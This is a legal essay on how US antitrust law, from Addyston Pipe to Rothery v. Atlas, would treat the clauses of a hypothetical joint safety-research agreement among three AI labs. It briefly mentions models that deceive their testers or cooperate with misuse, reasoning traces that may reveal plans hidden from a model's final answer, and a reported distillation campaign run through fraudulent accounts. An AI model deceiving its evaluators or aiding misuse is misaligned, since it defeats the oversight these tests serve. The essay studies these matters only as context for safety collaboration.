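# Ancillary Restraints and Joint AI Safety Research: Which Terms US Antitrust Law Would Allow

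## The legal test and a sample agreement among three AI labs

In US antitrust law, a restraint is any term by which a party gives up some freedom to compete. A restraint is ancillary if it is subordinate to a legitimate collaboration between businesses and reasonably necessary to it. Suppose two drug companies develop a vaccine together, and each promises not to use the other's laboratory data for anything else. Each has given up a way of competing, but neither would share its data without the promise. If the same companies simply agreed to keep their prices up, that would be a naked restraint, which is an agreement between competitors that limits competition and serves no legitimate collaboration. Courts condemn most naked restraints but allow many ancillary ones.

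The difference now matters to frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and researchers, but they have also begun to work together on safety, such as by checking whether a model deceives its testers or resists attempts to misuse it. Any serious contract for that work will contain restrictions. Some will resemble the vaccine promise, some will be more like the price agreement, and a few are hard to classify.

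### Section 1 and who can enforce it

The governing rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read it as a ban on unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains someone and a literal reading would outlaw almost all of them. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it covers three labs that agree to delay their models but not a lab that delays its own model because its own staff are worried.

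The Justice Department can ask a court to end an unlawful agreement, and it can prosecute the worst kinds, such as price fixing, as crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue. Private parties can claim treble damages (three times their loss) plus legal fees if the agreement has injured their business or property. If it threatens such a loss, they can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. A plaintiff can collect the full trebled amount from any one participant, so a lab that gained little from an agreement could end up paying for all of them.

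Customers are the obvious private plaintiffs. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI. Rivals would find it harder to sue. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that favours strict enforcement, points out that merely losing sales to a more efficient collaboration is not an injury antitrust law recognises, and that a court will dismiss such a case early.

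### Three standards of review

Courts judge a restraint by one of three standards, and the choice of standard often decides the case.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns a type of agreement without examining its actual effects or justification. The rule covers price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets between rivals, because judges have seen enough of these agreements to presume harm. Under the rule of reason, a court examines market power, harm to competition, benefits and whether there are less restrictive ways to achieve those benefits. Market power is the ability to raise price, or reduce output or quality, without losing the gain to rivals. The quick look, which falls between these two tests, is a shortened rule of reason for restraints whose harm is obvious. The defendant must justify the restraint before the plaintiff has proved anything about the market.

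The Supreme Court restated the steps of the rule of reason in NCAA v. Alston (2021). College athletes had challenged the limits that the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs most American college sport, placed on what colleges could give them. The burden of proof moves back and forth:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect. The athletes showed that the colleges dominated the market for their labour and used the limits to hold down their compensation.
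2. The defendant must then show a procompetitive reason for the restraint. The association argued that fans value college sport because the players are amateurs.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit. The athletes won at this point on education-related benefits, such as scholarships for graduate study, since the colleges could allow those and still refuse to pay salaries.

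The American Antitrust Institute reports that the federal appeals courts are split on whether a plaintiff who fails at the third step can still win at a fourth, where the court weighs the restraint's harm against its benefit. The answer matters when a restraint does a great deal of harm and a little good, and no milder term would do the same good. The defendant wins if the test ends at three steps but may well lose if there is a fourth. In its last two rule-of-reason cases, the Supreme Court described three steps, in remarks that did not settle the question, while citing authority that includes the balancing. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and so most of the frontier labs, held in Epic Games v. Apple (2023) that its precedents require the fourth step, though the judges doubted its value.

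The dispute is less important than it may seem, because one study of cases from 1977 to 2009 found that only 3% reached balancing. But the cases that do reach it involve both real benefits and real harms, and a joint safety programme among the leading labs could easily be one of them.

A second difficulty is that safety does not automatically count as a benefit at step 2. In National Society of Professional Engineers (1978), an engineers' association forbade its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unsafe. One respondent in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, thought that the decision arguably bars any weighing of competitive harm against other kinds of benefit. In many situations, the labs can answer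 that a safer model is a better product, and that a set of tests no lab would have built alone is a new product. But they would have to defend the agreement on those grounds and prove the benefits.

The American Antitrust Institute would also require the benefit to fall in the same market as the harm, so labs could not justify lower pay for researchers by arguing that customers get safer models. This requirement seems less settled than the Institute suggests. In Alston, the NCAA defended a restraint on athletes by arguing that it benefited fans, and the Court allowed this argument because the athletes had not objected to it.

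### The ancillary restraints test

If courts applied the per se rule to every restrictive term that rivals sign, they would destroy a lot of useful joint work. The ancillary restraints test, which goes back to the Addyston Pipe decision of 1898, prevents this. It has two parts:

- **Relation.** The restraint must be reasonably related to a genuine collaboration, in which the partners combine staff, equipment, data or something else of value.
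- **Reasonable necessity.** The restraint must be reasonably necessary to achieve the procompetitive benefits of that collaboration.

Two labs could sign a contract for joint research and, in the same document, promise to charge the same price for their chatbots. Even if the research is genuine, the price term fails the first part of the test because it has no connection with the research, so it remains a naked restraint. Otherwise, as the leading antitrust treatise warns, any cartel could escape the per se rule by attaching its agreement to a lawful deal.

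The second part of the test, reasonable necessity, is a looser standard than strict necessity. Courts disagree about how much looser it is and which side has to prove reasonable necessity, as Aya v. AMN (2021) and Deslandes v. McDonald's (2023) illustrate.

A restraint that passes both parts escapes the per se rule, but the court then applies the rule of reason and can still find it illegal. Suppose the two drug companies make nearly all the country's vaccines and their promise about the data lasts ten years. The promise relates to the joint work, and some promise of the kind is necessary. A plaintiff might still prove that the ten-year term kept a better vaccine off the market and that three years would have protected both companies just as well. The court can therefore consider a milder term twice, first when it decides whether the restraint is ancillary and again at step 3.

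An ancillary restraint also does not necessarily get the full rule of reason. The American Antitrust Institute proposes a quick look for every ancillary term that would otherwise be per se illegal, so the partners would have to justify a price or market-division term even if no one had yet proved market power. The Institute proposes this partly because it thinks courts now move too readily from the strictest standard to the most lenient. For joint research, however, Congress guaranteed the rule of reason to qualifying ventures in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

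### Where official guidance stands

In April 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued their Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which gave companies official guidance for more than two decades. The guidelines included both parts of the ancillary restraints test, though not its name, and a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. They did not bind judges, who seldom cited them, but business lawyers relied on them when advising clients.

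The two agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, they did so because the text had fallen behind the case law and did not address technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing. They issued no replacement and told companies to read the statutes and the cases. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal and later said that it "left millions of businesses in the dark".

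On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. Its topics include joint licensing, information sharing and collaborations that affect workers, all of which would come up in a research agreement between labs. The agencies later moved the closing date for comments from 24 April to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026).

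Much of the argument since then has been about safe harbours. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), published in July while the revision was still under way, several experts asked for them to be restored, saying that clients need bright-line rules. The American Antitrust Institute wants none, arguing that powerful firms structure their dealings to fit whatever the agencies declare safe. This may not matter much for the leading AI labs, because three of them together would probably exceed 20% of any market a court was likely to define.

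There was no sign of a replacement text by early December 2026. In mid-November, experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted were still asking for guidance on AI safety cooperation, though most opposed a special exemption. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One of these respondents wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

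Officials have not been especially encouraging. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. But in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official says enforcers need to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem. Some practitioners think the labs worry too much. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the talk of an antitrust waiver suggests. For now, labs have to work out how much room there is from decided cases.

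### What the labs have done together

In the best-documented collaboration, in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI models including o3. Both labs relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, but the models were already on the market, and OpenAI used Anthropic's ordinary public interface for software developers.

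The exercise produced useful comparisons. On tests for hallucination (inventing false facts), the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and hallucinated more. OpenAI also said Anthropic's tests confirmed weaknesses that OpenAI was already working on, such as its models' tendency to cooperate with misuse.

AI companies also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the forum's voluntary information-sharing arrangement and notes that very few details are public. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an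 antitrust waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He compared the effort to safety cooperation among airlines. The same article mentions a Senate bill with a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain AI threats, but describes the odds of any AI legislation passing before the end of the year as slim.

The 2025 exercise covered only released models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the labs may have feared regulators' attention, though this is a guess about their motive. A simpler explanation, compatible with the first, is that testing a product anyone can buy reveals few secrets, so the partners need few promises from each other. Testing an unreleased model would reveal more, so they would need more promises.

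Outside testers already get access to different versions of a model. For OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that third-party assessors received early checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in training, and the final candidates for launch. The deepest access OpenAI gave any outside evaluator included versions without the usual safety filters or the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

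If a competitor did the testing, its staff would learn what the next model can do and roughly when to expect it. They could train their own model on its answers. They would also know about flaws the owner had not yet fixed, and they would spend months working with the owner's best safety researchers, whom they might want to hire. No lab would agree to this without some restrictions on its partners, and the ancillary restraints test exists to accommodate that kind of need. But labs may also want restrictions that go well beyond that need.

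### The sample agreement

The following agreement is hypothetical. Three leading labs, which sell competing models and recruit from the same small pool of researchers, set up a safety research programme for two years. They test each other's unreleased models, lend staff to the programme (lawyers call this secondment) and build a joint suite of safety tests that outsiders can license. So there is a genuine collaboration here, with real resources in it. The contract has seven clauses:

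1. **Use limit.** Members may use shared models and results only for safety research. This stops a lab from improving its own products with what it learns inside a rival's.
2. **Outside work.** No member may support a competing safety programme. The labs would say that they want to prevent free riding, which is taking the benefit of another party's investment without paying for it. The clause would also deny other programmes the support of three leading labs.
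3. **Joint licensing.** The programme sets one licence fee for the jointly built test suite. The members do not compete with each other on its price.
4. **Release rules.** A board of executives from the three labs decides what safeguards each member's own models need before release. Those models belong to the individual labs, and the programme does not sell them.
5. **Publication embargo.** Joint findings stay unpublished for 90 days or until all members have fixed the flaw. Attackers get less warning, and so do customers.
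6. **Non-solicitation.** No member recruits seconded staff during the programme or for 12 months afterwards. A researcher who applies for a job unprompted may still get it; a no-hire clause would rule that out too.
7. **Pace of development.** No member releases a model above a set capability level until all three agree. Each lab thereby gets a veto over its rivals' most advanced products.

A court might judge the clauses of this contract separately. Under the 2000 guidelines, the agencies assessed several agreements together only if their benefits and harms were too intertwined to separate, and the American Antitrust Institute wants any new guidelines to keep that limit. Its example is McDonald's, which defended a ban on its restaurants hiring each other's workers as part of the franchise system, although the company had already dropped the ban and the franchises had carried on without it.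 Likewise, the labs could defend clause 7 by pointing to what they learn from testing each other's models only if they could show that the testing depends on the clause.

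## Addyston Pipe (1898): how naked and ancillary restraints were first told apart

The ancillary restraints test comes from a lawsuit over cast-iron pipe, which American cities in the 1890s bought in bulk to carry water and gas. The law required cities to invite bids so that pipe makers would compete on price. In December 1894, six makers in Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee and Alabama agreed to stop competing while pretending they still did. The federal government sued them under Section 1, lost at trial, and won on appeal in February 1898. Judge William Howard Taft, later president and then chief justice, wrote the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co*.

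### How the pipe makers divided the work

The companies began by reserving cities for each other. For example, Addyston took Cincinnati, the Anniston company took Atlanta, and Howard-Harrison of Bessemer, Alabama, took St. Louis. Any member could sell in the rest of their "pay territory", which covered 36 states and territories, but owed the association a bonus, usually $1 to $4 a ton, for the members to divide. By May 1895 they had found that this arrangement raised prices only in the reserved cities.

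The members replaced the fixed bonus with an auction. For each job outside the reserved cities, a central board set the customer's price, and the members bid privately for the job. The member that offered the largest bonus won. The others shared the bonus and sent the customer higher bids to make the bidding look competitive.

Under this system a company could profit by letting others make the pipe. In January 1896 the Chattanooga foundry told its representative on the board how high to bid, and to let the others have the work if they went higher, because "it will be more money to us to take the bonus".

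The St. Louis contract of February 1896, for 2,800 tons, shows what this cost a customer. The association had reserved the city for Howard-Harrison, so it held no auction and fixed the price at $24 a ton and the bonus at $6.50. Howard-Harrison's vice-president wrote to the other members beforehand, asking them to bid at least $27 and explaining, "It will be necessary to have two outside bidders." Addyston bid $24.37 and Dennis Long & Co. of Louisville bid $24.57, both below the $27 requested but high enough to lose.

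| | Per ton | For 2,800 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Price St. Louis paid | $24.00 | $67,200 |
| Bonus to the pool | $6.50 | $18,200 |
| Left for Howard-Harrison | $17.50 | $49,000 |
| Price at which Chattanooga could have delivered at a profit | $17–18 | $47,600–50,400 |

St. Louis therefore paid roughly $17,000 to $20,000 more than it needed to. Nearly all of the overcharge went into the pool as the bonus, leaving Howard-Harrison with about what an honest bid would have brought in. The stenographer who gave the government copies of the association's minutes and letters likewise testified that the bonuses were the amount by which the scheme had raised prices above a reasonable level. The companies denied this and accused the stenographer of betraying them for money, but they never disputed the accuracy of the copies.

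### The companies' defence

The trial judge had dismissed the case in 1897. According to Letwin's *The First Decade of the Sherman Act*, the main reason was that the companies were manufacturers who affected interstate commerce only indirectly, but sworn statements from satisfied customers also influenced the decision.

On appeal the companies argued that the Sherman Act outlawed only what the common law, the rules judges had built up case by case, already refused to enforce. The common law, they said, allowed restraints that were partial and reasonable. They called theirs partial because they had no more than 30% of the country's capacity and left the north-eastern states alone, and reasonable because unrestrained competition would have ruined them and their prices were fair.

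Taft could have rejected the companies' argument by citing the Trans-Missouri case, in which the Supreme Court had held a year earlier that the Act covered every restraint of trade, reasonable or not. But that case was about railroads, and Letwin thinks Taft was unsure that it applied to ordinary manufacturers. So Taft set out to show that the companies would lose even under the common law they relied on.

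### Taft's argument

Taft started with what the Sherman Act had changed. Before 1890, courts would not enforce an unreasonable restraint, but it was not a crime and its victims could not claim damages. The Act now made the pipe makers' agreement illegal if it would have been void at common law and affected trade between states.

Next he asked why courts enforced any promises not to compete. At first they seem to have enforced none, because a tradesman who gave up his trade might become a burden on the public and would leave his rivals with less competition. Over time they saw that some of these promises helped trade. In Mitchel v. Reynolds, an English case of 1711, the seller of a bakehouse had promised not to compete with the buyer. Without such a promise, a seller could open a shop nearby and win back the old customers, so nobody would pay much for an established business.

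Taft sorted the promises that courts generally upheld into five classes:

1. The seller of a business promises not to compete with the buyer in a way that reduces the value of what was sold.
2. A partner who leaves a firm promises not to compete with it.
3. A partner promises not to compete with the firm, or otherwise interfere with its business, while the partnership lasts.
4. The buyer of property promises not to use it to compete with the business that the seller has kept.
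5. An employee promises not to compete with the employer after leaving.

Taft did not claim that the list was complete. Each promise on it was part of a lawful contract with another main purpose, such as a sale, a partnership or a job, and protected one party's interest in that contract. He concluded that courts could enforce a restraint only if it was "merely ancillary to the main purpose of a lawful contract" and necessary to protect such an interest.

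The court can also use the main contract to judge how much restraint is too much, because its purpose, in Taft's words, "suggests the measure of protection needed". For the bakehouse, a judge can ask how far people travel for bread and how long a new owner needs to win their loyalty. A promise not to bake in the same neighbourhood may be about right, but a promise never to bake anywhere in England would cover places where the seller could not realistically compete with the buyer. The answer depends on the business, and Taft accepted that courts had upheld promises with no geographical limit where the buyer needed them. Any restraint beyond that need was void because it burdened one party without helping the other and tended towards monopoly.

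The pipe makers had no main contract. They had not merged their foundries, sold each other any plant or set up a firm to make pipe together. They had only promised each other not to compete freely. Without a main contract to measure the restraint against, a judge could have decided whether it went too far only by relying on a personal opinion about how much competition the country needed. Taft said that courts which had tried to do this had "set sail on a sea of doubt". Rooney (2021) notes that the label "naked" for such agreements came later, from the judge and scholar Robert Bork.

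### Why a reasonable price was no defence

The companies produced many statements from buyers who thought they had paid a fair price. Taft did not consider the issue important, because an agreement of this kind gave its members the power to charge unreasonable prices whenever they chose, even if they had not done so yet. He also cited an Ohio case about salt producers, in which the judges had refused to inquire how badly a price agreement had hurt the public.

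He answered the claim on its facts anyway. The Chattanooga foundry could make pipe for $15 a ton, including a reasonable profit, and deliver it to Atlanta for $17 to $18, but the association's rules forbade it to bid less than $24.25 there. The 30% figure was also misleading, because pipe is heavy and rivals in the East had to spend $2 to $6 a ton more on freight to reach most of the pay territory. The six could therefore raise their prices by nearly that much without being undercut.

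The false bids were a further ground for liability. They defrauded the cities, and Taft held that these illegal means made the arrangement a conspiracy, whatever excuse the companies had for combining.

### What the Supreme Court affirmed and narrowed

The companies appealed again and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in December 1899 (*Addyston Pipe and Steel Company v. United States*). Most of the argument was about the power of Congress. The companies said Congress could not regulate private contracts, relying on the E. C. Knight case of 1895, in which the Court had left a sugar-refining monopoly alone because refining was manufacture and not commerce. Justice Rufus Peckham replied that the pipe agreement directly controlled sales between states. He wrote that Congress could forbid a contract with that direct effect, as opposed to one that had an innocent purpose and affected interstate trade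 only incidentally.

This sounds much like Taft. Carstensen, in *Lost in (Doctrinal) Translation*, equates Peckham's "direct" restraints with Taft's naked ones, and points out that in two 1898 cases, Hopkins and Anderson, the Court allowed livestock traders in Kansas City to keep rules that helped them run a shared market. The match is less exact than he suggests. By the Court's own account, the government lost Hopkins because the traders' business was not interstate commerce. Anderson is better evidence, since there the Court found that the agreement had a purpose other than restraining interstate trade and affected that trade only indirectly.

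Peckham quoted Taft's findings on prices at length and agreed that the companies had charged too much, so the Court did not have to decide whether fair prices would have been a defence. Taft's view eventually prevailed. Kovacic's *The Future Adaptation of the Per Se Rule of Illegality* (2021) records that the Court first called price fixing "illegal per se" in Socony-Vacuum (1940).

The Court also narrowed the order against the companies. The Sixth Circuit had told the trial court to ban the combination entirely, but Peckham limited the ban to interstate trade. The Sherman Act therefore did not stop the two Alabama members from agreeing on their bids for pipe to be delivered in Alabama. This limit would be little help to AI labs, which sell the same models to customers in every state.

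### Was Taft's history selective?

Taft presented his rule as a summary of the common law, but several scholars doubt that it was one. Kovacic calls it a "much-debated synthesis" and, citing Grady's *Toward a Positive Economic Theory of Antitrust* (1992), says that Taft disregarded decisions in which courts had examined whether non-ancillary restraints were reasonable. Carstensen, who admires the opinion, agrees that it rejected a substantial part of the case law of the day.

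Letwin describes how Taft dealt with cases that went against his position. An English court had approved a deal among firms that unloaded ships in Melbourne, and Taft cited a contrary Illinois decision. He countered a Canadian case about salt with one from Ohio, and discounted a Wisconsin case partly because it was old. These answers are not strong, because a contrary ruling from another court shows that judges disagreed, but not which of them had the common law right.

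Taft rejected Leslie v. Lorillard, in which a New York court upheld a contract where one steamship company paid another to stop competing on the route to Norfolk. The court reasoned that competition can go so far "as to become a general evil". If Taft had followed that decision, labs worried about an AI race could ask a judge to uphold a bare agreement to slow down by arguing that competition in AI had gone too far.

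*Recovering the Moral Economy Foundations of the Sherman Act* (Paul 2021) disputes the history more fundamentally. It argues that common-law judges tried to separate fair from unfair coordination and did not punish coordination as such. *The Lost Origins of Antitrust* (Magnuson 2026) makes a similar claim about Congress, arguing that it wanted to channel cooperation, not eliminate it. The pipe makers would probably have lost under a fairness test too, given their false bids. Labs that openly announced a joint pause might have done better under that test.

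The critics seem to be right that the cases were more divided than Taft's conclusion implies, but this weakens his rule less than it weakens his account of the cases. Taft named the main contrary decisions and argued against them, and he had some twenty decisions on his side. His worry about judges deciding how much competition is desirable also does not depend on how many cases supported each side. Modern courts have revived the test, notably in Rothery v. Atlas Van Lines (1986), so a lab would gain little today by attacking its origins.

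### A safety programme with no research in it

Suppose the three labs in the sample agreement appoint a board and announce their safety programme in a press release, but share no models, lend no staff and do no joint research. Three of the seven clauses then have nothing to apply to, since there are no shared results to misuse, no test suite to license and no findings to hold back. The other four clauses, on outside work, release rules, recruitment and the pace of development, still restrict the labs.

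Applying Taft's test means crossing out the promises of restraint and checking what the contract still requires anyone to do. In the bakehouse case, the seller still has to hand over the building and the buyer still has to pay. In the original sample agreement, the labs still have to test each other's models and build the test suite. In the sham version, the board still meets but has nothing to do, so the restraints are naked because they are the whole agreement.

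The question at this stage is whether the contract contains anything besides the restraint, not whether the parties would still go ahead without it. The buyer of the bakehouse might well have refused to buy without the promise, but this counts in the promise's favour because it suggests that the sale needed it.

The labs might reply that their pause is short and that they sincerely believe it makes the world safer. Sincerity would not supply a main contract. Nor could a court tell whether the pause was short enough. If the labs were really testing each other's models, a judge could ask how long the tests take. Without any tests, the choice between three months and three years depends on how dangerous the judge thinks AI is, which is the sort of question Taft wanted to keep out of court. (Buist v. Anthropic, filed in 2026, concerns an alleged agreement on the pace of development.)

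A token programme, in which the labs share one outdated model and lend two junior researchers for a month, would be harder to judge, because a little real work would remain if the restraints were crossed out. Taft knew of similar cases, in which companies had used genuine sales and partnerships as part of a plan to bring a whole industry under one management. He said that in those cases the restraint had become the main purpose and the sale was ancillary to it. But he added that courts had required proof of an actual intent to monopolise, so a plaintiff who relied on those cases might need internal documents like the ones the stenographer copied. It may be easier to attack the token programme by comparing each promise with the work the labs actually do. Testing one old model for a month gives them no obvious reason to hold back three new ones.

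## Rothery v. Atlas Van Lines (1986): limits on the use of shared resources

Under clause 1 of the sample agreement, the three labs may use each other's models and results only for safety research. The closest precedent is Rothery v. Atlas Van Lines, in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed a moving company to stop its agents from using its trucks, training and reputation to compete against it. The decision also revived Taft's test, which the Supreme Court had seemed to abandon in two cases in 1967 and 1972.

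### Atlas and its agents

Atlas was the sixth-largest van line in the United States, but about 490 independent moving companies did most of the physical work. These agents found customers, packed their belongings and drove the shipments across the country. Atlas set the rates, planned the routes, found return loads so that trucks did not come home empty, trained drivers, insured the goods and advertised nationally.

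In *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines*, the trial judge, Oberdorfer (1984), noted that 91 of Atlas's agents also held their own federal licences to move goods between states. Such an agent could carry a job for Atlas or, if its licence covered the route, keep the job for itself. Even on its own jobs, it could use Atlas-leased trucks, Atlas-trained crews, Atlas uniforms and the help of other Atlas agents at the destination.

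For a long time regulation kept this problem small. The Interstate Commerce Commission gave agents few licences, usually for small areas, and made them charge the same rates on their own jobs as on Atlas's. Between 1979 and 1981 the commission and Congress removed most of these limits. An agent could then use a truck in Atlas's colours to undercut Atlas on long-distance moves. Congress also made van lines liable for agents who appeared to be acting for them, so Atlas could face a claim over a job that had earned it nothing.

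In February 1982 Atlas announced that it would drop any agent that kept competing with it. Agents could still compete through a separate company, but only under a new name and without using Atlas's facilities or services. By the time the rule took effect, 48 of the 91 agents had set up separate companies and 20 had given up their own interstate business. Atlas dismissed 12 and the other 11 left. A group of present and former agents sued under Section 1.

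### How free riding erodes investment

Suppose Atlas can give an agent's driver up to three days of training, at a cost of $100 a day. Trained drivers break less furniture and win more repeat business, so the first day adds $300 to the profit on that driver's jobs, the second adds $200 and the third $150. Each day adds more profit than it costs, but Atlas collects the extra profit only on the jobs the agent carries for Atlas.

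| Share of jobs carried for Atlas | Atlas's gain from day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Days Atlas will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 | $200 | $150 | 3 |
| 60% | $180 | $120 | $90 | 2 |
| 40% | $120 | $80 | $60 | 1 |
| 30% | $90 | $60 | $45 | 0 |

When the agent keeps 40% of the jobs, Atlas cancels the third day of training, even though that day costs $100 and would produce a gain of $150. The agent won't pay for it either, because its share of the gain is $60, so customers get worse movers than they would have paid for. If the agent keeps 70% of the jobs, Atlas stops paying for training altogether. That agent would gain enough from training its own driver to pay for it, but would have little reason to pay for things that serve all 490 agents, such as national advertising.

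Atlas could in principle have charged the agents for what they used. According to the appeals court, they paid only for printed forms and for a service that settled accounts between agents. But many of the benefits were hard to divide between Atlas's jobs and the agents' own. Atlas could bill for a truck by the mile, but it would have struggled to bill for a driver's skill or its own national reputation. (The same court later set limits on the free-riding argument in PolyGram v. FTC.)

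### Why the court upheld the rule

Atlas's first defence was that there was no agreement for the court to judge, because its own board had adopted the rule and a company cannot conspire with itself. Oberdorfer accepted this. Bork (1986), in *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines, Inc*, the opinion for the appeals court, did not. Every agent was an actual or potential competitor of Atlas, and every agent that stayed had accepted a limit on that competition. Six of the 11 board members also represented agents. The rule was therefore a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors. (American Needle v. NFL deals with the same single-company defence.)

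The agents argued that the rule was a boycott, since Atlas and the agents who complied refused to deal with those who did not. The Supreme Court had often described boycotts as illegal per se. Bork answered that any group with standards refuses to deal with people who fail to meet them. If that were automatically illegal, a law firm could not turn down an applicant, and Atlas would have to take on every trucker who applied, whatever the trucker's safety record. He also relied on Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985), in which a buying cooperative had expelled a member and the Supreme Court held that a court should presume harm only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something rivals need to compete.

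Bork wrote that an ancillary restraint must be "subordinate and collateral to a separate, legitimate transaction", meaning that it makes the transaction work better. If a restraint is so broad that part of it suppresses competition without creating any efficiency, he wrote, it is "to that extent, not ancillary". A court can therefore uphold only the part of a clause that helps the joint work.

Atlas's rule passed. The network was a real collaboration, and the rule stopped agents from competing with Atlas at Atlas's expense.

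The main obstacle was the Topco case of 1972. Topco, a cooperative of 25 supermarket chains, gave its members exclusive territories for its own-label groceries. The Supreme Court held this illegal per se, even though the chains were small and the cooperative was genuine. Bork concluded that three later decisions had effectively overruled Topco. The Supreme Court has not gone that far, and it cited Topco in Palmer v. BRG of Georgia (1990) when it condemned a deal between two bar-exam course providers to divide the country between them.

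### The weight of a 6% share

Atlas and its agents had between 5.1% and 6% of the interstate market for moving used household goods. If they had cut back their services to push up prices, the firms with the rest of the market would have taken their customers. Bork also concluded that a group this small must have been trying to run its own business better, because it could not have been trying to restrict the industry's output and "[n]o third possibility suggests itself."

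Bork supported this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding the squares of the firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. He calculated about 520 for the moving industry, and the government's guidelines treated anything under 1,000 as unconcentrated. The shares he listed give about 650. He seems to have left out the third-largest firm, whose 11.41% share adds about 130 points, but the corrected figure is still well below 1,000.

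Because Atlas's market share was small, Bork was also not concerned about how far the rule went. Oberdorfer had counted it in Atlas's favour that agents could continue their own business through separate companies, which was milder than an outright ban. Bork thought this made no difference. He wrote that once it is clear that a restraint can only be meant to improve efficiency, its degree is "a matter of business rather than legal judgment".

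Judge Patricia Wald agreed that Atlas should win, but objected to letting market share alone decide the case. She argued that the Supreme Court had never settled whether antitrust law is concerned only with price and output, and that it had examined the benefits of restraints even where the defendants had huge market shares. She preferred the traditional weighing of harms against benefits, though she admitted it was "untidy". She was also uneasy about the 6% figure, because the agents had offered evidence that Atlas had 30% and 40% of the business in some local markets and 60% in a large one.

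Bork replied that the agents had conceded a national market and had not shown that local markets were separate. If Atlas raised its prices in one city, other movers could send trucks there. He also complained that Wald had not explained how a judge should weigh harms against benefits without market shares.

Bork was probably right about the trucks, and his objection to weighing harms against benefits is hard to answer. But Alston's three steps are closer to Wald's approach, since they consider a restraint's benefits and whether less restrictive alternatives exist. Atlas would probably still win today, because a plaintiff could hardly prove substantial harm from a firm with 6% of the market. The disagreement between the two judges matters more for a group with a large market share.

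### Three bans inside clause 1

The sample agreement's one-sentence use limit forbids at least three things. A lab may not train its own models on a partner's outputs, compare a partner's models with its own for commercial reasons, or use what it learns about safety from the programme in its products. Since a court can judge the parts of a restraint separately, each ban needs its own justification.

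**Training on a partner's outputs.** Distillation is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Labs often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can use distillation to copy abilities it did not pay to develop. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

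Those accounts could obtain only what ordinary customers see. Companies usually hide a model's full reasoning from users, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes that reasoning as a prime target for distillers. But a partner that tests an unreleased model for deception would want to read the reasoning, because it may reveal a plan that doesn't appear in the model's final answer. The owner would then be giving this material to a direct rival. Without the rival's promise not to train on it, the owner would contribute less, as Atlas does in the training example, perhaps by offering an older model or only the model's final answers.

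So this ban protects the sharing, and it barely reduces competition, because no lab could train on a rival's unreleased model before the programme existed. But it should cover only material from the programme. Some labs also publish models under licences that let anyone distil them, and a promise not to use those would take away an option every other company has.

A tester with access to a partner's next model could use it for competitive benchmarking, by measuring how well the model writes software and telling its own sales team what is coming. The owner would have good reason to refuse access if testers were free to do this. A ban on this use may even help competition, since rivals who know exactly how good each other's next models are can more easily decide that they don't need to hurry.

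A ban on benchmarking released models is much harder to defend. Anyone can buy access to those models, so the ban protects nothing the programme has shared and does nothing for the research. It also suppresses competition, because customers rely on comparisons when they choose a model, and rival labs have the skill and motive to find each other's weak points.

**General safety know-how.** Suppose the programme finds a training method that makes models admit when they could not finish a task. Under clause 1 as written, no member could use the method in a product it sells. The labs could cite Atlas, because Bork counted driver training among the things agents were using at Atlas's expense. But Atlas had paid for that training, whereas the three labs would have paid for the new method together, so none of them would be free riding by using it. The ban would also undermine the labs' main justification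 for the programme, that it leads to safer products.

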